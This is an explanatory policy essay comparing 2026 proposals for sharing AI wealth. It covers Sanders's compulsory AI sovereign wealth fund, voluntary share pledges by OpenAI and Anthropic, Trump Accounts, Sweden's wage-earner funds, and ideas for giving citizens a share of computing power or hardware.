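Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, the hardware inside them or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so someone who had owned 10 percent of it would own 5 percent. If it later issued more shares, for example to pay its staff, it would owe the government an equal number. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

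Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the comparison with existing sovereign funds because Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. DeHaven is right about the legal difference, and it could matter in court. Companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

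The other plans avoid that problem because they rely on consent. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, though its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's policy ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A person familiar with the talks told Axios for *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that they were very preliminary.

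Trump had already said in June that he would meet AI companies about giving Americans a stake in them, but no legal mechanism existed, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. He had ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. DeHaven says no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. The administration has still acquired shares in more than a dozen companies, partly by converting government loans, according to the American Action Forum's *AI brought to you by the feds*. As of July, the White House had published no details of its plans for AI companies, the Congressional Research Service found.

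In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay "specific populations", such as workers whom AI has harmed. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and nobody outside Anthropic has a right to a payment from it. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

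Taxpayers provide the first $1,000 in a Trump Account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into a fund that holds shares in many American companies. Families and employers can add money. California is studying universal basic capital too, but until the study leads to a law, there are no shares or payments to compare.

### How much each person would get

Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is about $20,500 for each American. A 5 percent annual payout would total $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. A family of four would get about $4,100, somewhat less than an Alaskan family of four received from the state's dividend this year.

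This would be about 7 percent of a $15,000 basic income. For the fund to pay the full amount, the companies would have to be worth about $205 trillion, almost 15 times their current value.

Even the $1,000 is not guaranteed. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, but Congress would have to vote for the money and could use it for health care or housing instead of cheques. In Alaska, annual votes have reduced the dividend that residents receive.

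The fund could also struggle to raise cash for the payout. Under the bill, the payout can't require the fund to sell any shares, so much of the money would have to come from company dividends. Fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none, because they reinvest their profits. If these companies paid out 1 percent of their value a year, the fund would receive $70 billion, enough for about $205 a person. To provide the full $350 billion, they would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, since the other owners would get the same amount per share. The fund could use its votes to demand larger dividends, which would slow the companies' growth, or choose to sell shares and lose some of its votes.

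The voluntary plans are much smaller. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. An annual payout of 5 percent would give each person just over $6. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). Its fund's 5 percent would come to about $220 a person, which would pay $11 a year at the same rate. If both companies gave 5 percent to the public, each American would receive about $17 a year.

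A smaller group could receive more per person. *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, from eWeek, describes a Semafor report that officials had discussed putting AI shares into Trump Accounts. Roughly 14 million children qualify by birth date for the government's $1,000, and dividing OpenAI's 5 percent among them would give each about $3,000. Congress would probably have to change the law, which now limits the accounts to broad funds. Someone born in 2024 would get nothing, much like the Alaska Natives born just after the 1971 settlement.

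For mobility, the money that families add to Trump Accounts matters more than the government's $1,000 contribution. At a 5 percent return, that $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by age 18. A child whose family also adds the maximum of $5,000 a year would have about $143,000. Both children own an asset, but most of the difference between them comes from what their parents could afford to save. In an economy without wages, the parents who could save that much would mostly be those who already owned capital.

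### Who would vote the shares

Under Sanders's plan, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's approval, choosing four, including the chair, from the Senate majority leader's lists of candidates and three from the House Speaker's lists. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

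The commission would also choose directors for the companies' boards. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost shareholders money. For example, they could try to delay a dangerous AI model. But the public would be one of those shareholders, so the fund's two purposes, influence over AI and income for citizens, would sometimes conflict.

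Sanders's office presents the plan as a way to stop "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs" from deciding AI's future. The plan's seven commissioners would answer to the public in ways that company founders do not. Elected politicians would choose them, they could not own shares in AI companies, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. But the commission would still concentrate far more power than Norway's fund, where control is divided and votes in a company are limited to 10 percent.

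The fund could usually control a company with half of the votes. The other shareholders could not outvote it, and it would win whenever any of them voted with it or enough of them did not vote. A 5 percent stake would give the public very little say, and possibly none, because companies can separate ownership from voting rights.

Anthropic shows how. Its October 2026 filing to go public set out five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Four of them explain most of who controls the company:

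- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. It has a claim on profits and one vote per share, but all Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9 percent of the vote.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything and no claim on profits. A company that the seven co-founders own holds it.
- Class T, also a single share with no claim on profits, lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board.
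- Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A but normally no votes. Amazon and Google hold some of it, and so does the Public Benefit Fund.

Someone who bought every Class A share would own most of the company but still be outvoted by the founders' single share. Someone with 5 percent of the Class A shares would have about 2.5 percent of the vote. According to the filing, Class A shareholders' votes will not usually change any result, including who sits on the board. Investors paid a record $81.3 billion for shares on these terms, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

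The founders can each give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over the Class F vote. Their control would end only if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. Supporters can argue that such arrangements protect a company's mission from investors who want quick profits. The trust's members have some independence because their share gives them no claim on profits, but voters did not choose them and cannot remove them.

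Sanders seems to have anticipated this kind of structure. His bill would require each company to give the government half of every class of stock, regardless of the company's own rules. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1 percent equally, the government would have 25.05 percent from that class and 24.95 percent from Class A, for a total of exactly half. In the vote for a majority of the board, the government and the trust would have one share each, and the bill has no rule for breaking the tie.

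The table compares the plans as they stand.

| | Sanders's bill | Reported OpenAI stake | Anthropic's fund | Trump Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the shares | Compulsory tax in new shares | Gift from the company | Gift from the company | Bought with public and family money |
| Value at the start | About $20,500 per American | About $125 per American | About $220 per American | $1,000 per eligible child |
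| Who votes them | Seven commissioners | Undecided | Normally nobody | Managers of the index funds |
| Who is paid | Everyone, or public services | Undecided | Whomever the company chooses | The child |
| Can a citizen sell the claim? | No | Undecided | No | Yes, from about age 18, with tax and often a penalty |
| Who can change the rules | Congress and the president | Undecided | Anthropic | Congress and the president |

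*Values calculated from the valuations that Sanders's office, Tom's Hardware and Combs give, for a population of about 341 million.*

Citizens can sell only one of the claims in the table, and it is also the only one they could use to start a business. But like the index funds described earlier, it gives them no votes of their own. Sanders's bill would give the public votes but give individuals no assets, so for recipients it would work like a transfer.

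### A regulator that owns shares

The government would have a reason to be lenient with companies it partly owned. DeHaven notes that it already buys these companies' products, taxes them, investigates them and can take them to court. Axios makes the same point about OpenAI, noting that the government might have to decide whether to limit the release of a model whose profits it would share. According to Tom's Hardware, the reports of a government stake in the company came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

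One reply is that the government already profits from these companies through taxes. At the standard 21 percent rate, it collects $21 million of a $100 million profit. If it owned 5 percent of the shares, it would have a claim to 5 percent of the remaining $79 million, for a total of about $25 million. With half the shares, its total would be $60.5 million. On these figures, a 5 percent stake would make the conflict only slightly worse, while Sanders's plan would nearly triple the government's interest in the company's profits.

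This reply is less convincing when only a few companies have given shares. Corporate tax applies to every profitable company, so the government has little reason to favour one over its competitors. If OpenAI had given 5 percent and a rival nothing, officials would gain when OpenAI took the rival's customers. Altman's proposal that every leading lab contribute the same share would reduce this problem, but new companies would still start outside the arrangement.

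A second worry is that the government would rescue a failing company to protect its investment. Kimball (2026) raises this objection in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, and The Decoder, in *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, expects critics to see OpenAI's offer as insurance against bad bets. Sanders's bill bans the fund from spending money to prevent an AI company's failure. Congress could still use other money, and might well do so if voters were waiting for their $1,000.

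The fund would also own only AI companies. Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies in many industries, so the failure of a few hardly matters. If AI shares fell by half, payments from Sanders's fund would eventually fall by half. His office replies that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. That is true in that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but citizens who relied on the dividend would still have less to live on.

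A better reply is Korinek and Lockwood's argument that such shares insure people against the loss of wages. A person who still has a job can afford to lose $500 if AI falls short of expectations. But the companies that develop AI might not profit most from automation. The fund could guard against this by selling some AI shares and buying shares in other companies, though each sale would give up some of the votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

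Putting one commission's representatives on every board could also weaken competition. American antitrust law generally bars a person from serving as a director of two large competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals' conduct, but the American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition* doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the representatives had the same goals. Supporters might welcome some coordination, since companies racing one another have less time for safety. But representatives who met to agree on a safety test could also agree on prices, and higher prices would raise the fund's income.

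Political appointment is harder to defend. The two leaders who draw up the lists of candidates often belong to the same party, as they will from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. The limit of four commissioners per party would still allow one side a majority. The bill doesn't stagger the seven commissioners' terms, so all of them could end at about the same time. Sanders's supporters can fairly tell people who prefer the present arrangement that founders and private trustees face no elections. But staggered terms and a lower limit on votes would reduce the danger without giving up public ownership.

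### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came closest to transferring voting shares from private owners on this scale. Its unions had negotiated similar pay for similar work in every company. This narrowed pay gaps, but the most profitable companies paid less than they could have afforded, and their owners kept the difference. In the 1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the country's main trade union confederation, was looking for a solution to this problem.

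Meidner proposed in 1975 that larger companies should issue new shares each year, worth 20 percent of their profits, to funds that the unions would run. No worker would receive shares of her own. If a company's profits were 10 percent of its value, the new shares would add 2 percent to the total each year. After *n* years, the other owners would have this fraction of the company:

*1 / 1.02ⁿ*

That falls to one half after 35 years. With profits of 20 percent, the funds would reach half in about 18 years. Sanders's bill would do this in one step.

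The confederation adopted the idea in 1976, but its political allies, the Social Democrats, were never comfortable with it. They lost power that year, though the plan was not their only trouble, and by the time they returned in 1982 they had greatly weakened it. In October 1983 some 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm. Two months later, as parliament debated the law, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, at his desk writing a rude verse about the funds.

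The law that passed set up five regional funds and paid for them with a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. The funds bought shares on the stock market, so companies no longer had to issue any. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, so the five together could hold at most 40 percent. Payments into the funds would stop in 1990. The funds never came near to controlling Swedish industry. A centre-right government took office in 1991 and abolished them, and much of the money went to foundations for scientific research.

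Meidner's method would have taken decades to transfer ownership, which gave opponents time to stop it, and they did so within a few years. Business owners could see exactly what they would lose. Workers would gain influence through union officials, but households received no payments from the funds, so none lost income when the funds disappeared. Tenants in Japan, by contrast, received their land within a few years and then voted to protect it.

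Sanders's plan avoids both weaknesses by moving the shares at once and promising people cash. Moving them at once would make the plan harder to reverse, but also makes it harder to pass. Swedish opponents objected to concentrating economic power in a few union officials, and the same objection applies to Sanders's seven commissioners.

### What the next Congress could do

Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), though the general idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in both parties. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely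 but would still need Trump's signature.

President Trump is unlikely to sign Sanders's compulsory tax. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts the tax with Trump's interest in voluntary stakes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a compulsory transfer probably has to wait at least until a new president takes office in January 2029. By then the companies may be worth far more, which would make a half stake more valuable and give their owners more money to fight the tax.

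Senate rules are another obstacle. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past determined opposition, but a tax can pass with a simple majority under a special budget procedure. That procedure excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so it might exclude the rules for the commission and company boards. If Congress passed the tax without those rules, the Treasury could hold half of the AI industry with no independent commission to vote the shares.

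A smaller deal looks more feasible. Companies could donate shares, Trump could put his name on the accounts that received them, and Democrats could insist that every child get the same amount. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 5 percent of its shares, the country's roughly 73 million children would each start with about $1,600. They could eventually sell the shares and spend the money as they liked, but the founders would still control Anthropic.

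## Would a share of computing power serve better than a share of companies?

Governments could also give citizens a share of AI companies' computing power instead of a share of the companies. Sam Altman suggested this on the All-In podcast in May 2024, apparently the first time the idea was aired publicly. According to TechSpot, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than UBI. Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. "You own like part of the productivity," he said, as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

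Altman has since returned to the idea without working it out. In February 2025 he floated a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely* (2025). In April 2026 he said he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. The newsletter writer Weeks quotes him saying that the collective ownership he now wanted "could be in compute or in equities or something else". Berggruen and Gardels note that it is still unclear how to divide up the compute in practice.

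Some governments already give computing time to selected users. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that offers researchers time on supercomputers and commercial cloud services. Applicants must propose a project, so the pilot is a poor guide to what ordinary people would do with compute they could sell.

### A quantity, a fraction or a machine

"A slice of compute" could mean at least three things. Each person could get a fixed quantity, such as a number of chip hours or tokens (the fragments of words that AI models read and write). Each person could get a fixed fraction of the country's computing capacity, however large it became. Or each person could own some of the hardware. These would be worth very different amounts within a few years, because AI is getting cheaper quickly.

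Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found, in this study for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If a government had promised everyone 1,000 such answers a month, each person's share would have been worth $300 a month at the start and 40 cents at the end.

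An entitlement to hours on a particular chip would lose value more slowly. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing power, which implies that computing power gets about 35 percent cheaper each year. The rest of the 13-fold fall presumably comes from better software and thinner profit margins. The holder would benefit from the better software because she could run next year's models on the same chip.

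The value of a fixed fraction depends on how much capacity there is as well as its price:

*value of the share = fraction × total capacity × price per unit of capacity*

Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. (The 4.6 in the title measures how much work AI agents could do with the chips, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips.) If the price of a unit of computing fell by 35 percent over the same year, a fixed share of total capacity would be worth 2.6 × 0.65, or about 1.7, times as much. The table shows what would happen to three entitlements worth $1,000 a year at the start if these rates continued.

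| Entitlement | Yearly value after one year | Yearly value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of today's AI service | $77 | $0.46 |
| Fixed number of hours on today's chips | $650 | $280 |
| Fixed fraction of total capacity | $1,700 | $4,900 |

*Illustrative values, calculated from the rates in Roodman and Bye and in Li.*

None of these rates is certain to last. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls fastest when an AI first achieves it, and that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. At 5-fold, the fixed amount of service would still be worth only $8 after three years. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the decline.

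Chip time could even become more expensive for a while. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage would raise the value of chip-hours and of a fixed share of computing power, but a promise of a particular model's output could still become worthless as better models replaced it, as might happen to a claim on GPT-7 once GPT-9 came out.

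The fixed fraction is therefore the most attractive of the three, but it would take more from the companies than the same fraction of their shares. Suppose a data centre takes in $100 million a year and spends $80 million on electricity, repairs and replacement chips. A tenth of its shares would entitle the public to $2 million of the $20 million profit, while a tenth of its capacity would be worth $10 million, or half the profit. Investors would build fewer data centres on those terms unless the government compensated them, which would require taxes.

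### How much each person would get

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use today's best models. If the number were 100 million and everyone on Earth got an equal share, each person could run one agent for about two hours a week. With models that need less computing power, the same chips could run billions of agents, which would give each person many more hours.

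A national scheme would give people much more in some countries than in others. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If Americans divided 72 million agents equally among themselves, each could run one for about five hours a day, though that would leave none for hospitals, companies or laboratories.

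The sums are small for now. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Divided equally among Americans, that much computing power would be worth about $117 per person a year. Matching a $15,000 basic income would take nearly 130 times as much.

### What people could do with it

A compute share might do more for mobility than a dividend because its value could depend on the person using it. Suppose two neighbours have identical shares. One sells hers for $1,000. The other knows what local builders need and uses his to run an agent that prepares their planning applications, which earns him $6,000. Talent would affect income again, as it does in a labour market, and he would not need savings or a loan to start.

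But he could do the same with $1,000 in cash, as long as computing power was for sale. A compute share would give him more than cash only if ordinary people couldn't buy enough at the market price, which can happen. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) notes that AI companies may be unable to serve all their customers when compute is short. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes often running out of tokens. In a severe shortage, companies might serve their biggest customers first, and a guaranteed share would then protect small users better than cash.

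The advantage would also shrink as more people did the same thing. If preparing an application takes $5 of computing and the first person to offer the service charges $100, he keeps $95. His neighbours have the same AI and can copy him, so the price falls towards $5. A rival who already has a thousand builders as customers, or years of records showing which applications succeed, can keep more of the profit. In other businesses the advantage would go to whoever owned a suitable site or a supply of cheap electricity. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman himself expected companies and land to make up most of the value in an AI economy, and proposed taxing both.

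The neighbour's knowledge of builders matters only while AI needs help from a person. AI still needs that help in many jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee when tested on tasks from its own work. While AI has such limits, a compute share can make a capable person much more productive. If machines could do everything, the neighbour's agent would run the business just as well for anyone else, and his share would be worth roughly what he could sell it for. Compute shares would therefore do less for mobility in the automated economy they are supposed to prepare for than while people still had wages.

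Some holders would still do better than others by luck. If millions of people set agents to work on their own ideas, a few would find something valuable, and some of them would come from families with nothing. This could restore part of the "wealth churn" that Trammell and Patel expect to disappear. But companies with more compute could try more ideas. By Altman's account in Axios, OpenAI's biggest user now uses roughly 100 billion tokens a month, about a million times as many as its biggest user did more than six years ago. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a company with a million times as much compute as a citizen would have a million times as many successes. Citizens could pool their shares to work on larger projects, but they would need someone to run the pool.

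Most people would probably sell their computing time. In the American cash trial, $1,000 a month did not make recipients significantly more likely to start a business, and running AI agents takes more effort than spending money. For anyone who sells every month, a compute share is a transfer whose size depends on the price of chip time. It would be a risky substitute for a basic income, because a glut of chips could cut the payment when rent was due. There might also be so few buyers that they could hold the price down.

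Selling a month's compute allowance would do less lasting damage than selling a Russian privatization voucher, because the seller would get another allowance the next month. The law would have to stop her from selling the right to all her future allowances, or compute could become as concentrated as Russian industry did. She also could not build wealth by saving her allowance, because unused chip time cannot be stored. She would have to sell the allowance and buy something that lasts, such as company shares.

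### Access that someone else controls

Giving more people the use of AI would not by itself give them control over it. Altman has warned against AI being controlled by a few companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026). But if citizens received their compute through OpenAI, the company would still run the machines, decide what people could do with them, and be able to suspend accounts. OpenAI's own staff experienced some of this dependence when the company's coding tool, Codex, broke down. Asked whether everyone had forgotten how to code, Altman said "not all the way", according to Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026).

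Goodman (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. She is responding to a manifesto in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the significant majority of compute should go towards people's individual goals. Goodman objects that the companies would still choose how to allocate it, and the public would have to trust them.

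She suggests borrowing from the rules for telephone networks and other utilities. A common carrier must serve all customers on fair terms, and a similar rule could stop a computing company from reserving its best chips for its own products or political friends. A compute share would then be a legal right that its holder could enforce in court. The right would still depend on judges and regulators willing to act against the company, and it would give citizens no say over what the company built next. Voting shares would give them a say in principle, although Anthropic's public shareholders have very little say in practice.

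An unconditional right of access would also be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an AI model that anyone can download broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A provider that watches for such attacks can stop some of them. The law would therefore have to let providers refuse certain uses, but they could abuse that power unless users could appeal quickly.

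### Owning the machines

People who ran AI on their own hardware would not need a provider's permission, and no company could switch it off. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced systems. A household could therefore run a fairly capable model at home, but it would have to pay for electricity and would still be behind competitors who used the newest models.

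Altman has argued against this kind of ownership, at least while memory chips are scarce. According to Holwerda's *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* (2026), he called it "quite terrible" for people to have memory in their own computers that they use 5 percent of the time. A data centre that kept the same memory busy 80 percent of the time would get 16 times as much work out of it. Altman has an obvious commercial interest here, but the arithmetic is right. People who own hardware at home waste capacity in return for independence. The hardware can also get more expensive. By February 2026, the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had risen more than 600 percent, according to Contrary Research.

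The most powerful chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Giving every American a $30,000 chip would cost about $10 trillion, more than the value of Sanders's proposed fund. At the 30 percent yearly depreciation that Albrecht suggests, each chip would be worth about $10,300 after three years. An owner who spent all the rental income would soon have an obsolete chip and no money to replace it. A company normally sets aside money for new equipment before it pays dividends, so most people have good reason to prefer shares.

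Citizens could own chips in a shared data centre, which would keep the chips busy and rent them out, but the operator would then have physical control of them. Trammell and Ho's "kill switch" is an extreme answer to this problem that could let owners shut down, redirect or even destroy their equipment. They connect it to an argument that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution because factories brought workers together in cities and employers needed them to read, which made it easier to organise strikes and demand the vote. Kill switches could restore some of that leverage.

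One person switching off their share would have almost no effect. If 300 million people each controlled an equal part of the country's computing power, it would take 30 million of them to shut down a tenth of it. A company with a fifth of its capacity in reserve could carry on as before. The owners would also lose their rental income during the shutdown, so people with nothing else to live on would give up first. A basic income would help them hold out, as a strike fund does, provided the government they were protesting against kept paying it.

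The switches would also create new dangers. Hospitals, power grids and food deliveries would depend on the same computers, so a shutdown could kill people who had no part in the dispute. If the shutdown destroyed the chips, they couldn't be restarted after the two sides settled. A hacker or foreign government that found a flaw in the switches might be able to turn everything off at once, and criminals could threaten owners or buy up their switches.

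Some of this risk is avoidable. The law could ban destruction, exempt essential services and require several days' notice, as many countries do for strikes in hospitals. Engineers could limit how much capacity went offline in an hour. But whoever ran the system that enforced these limits could also use it to block a shutdown.
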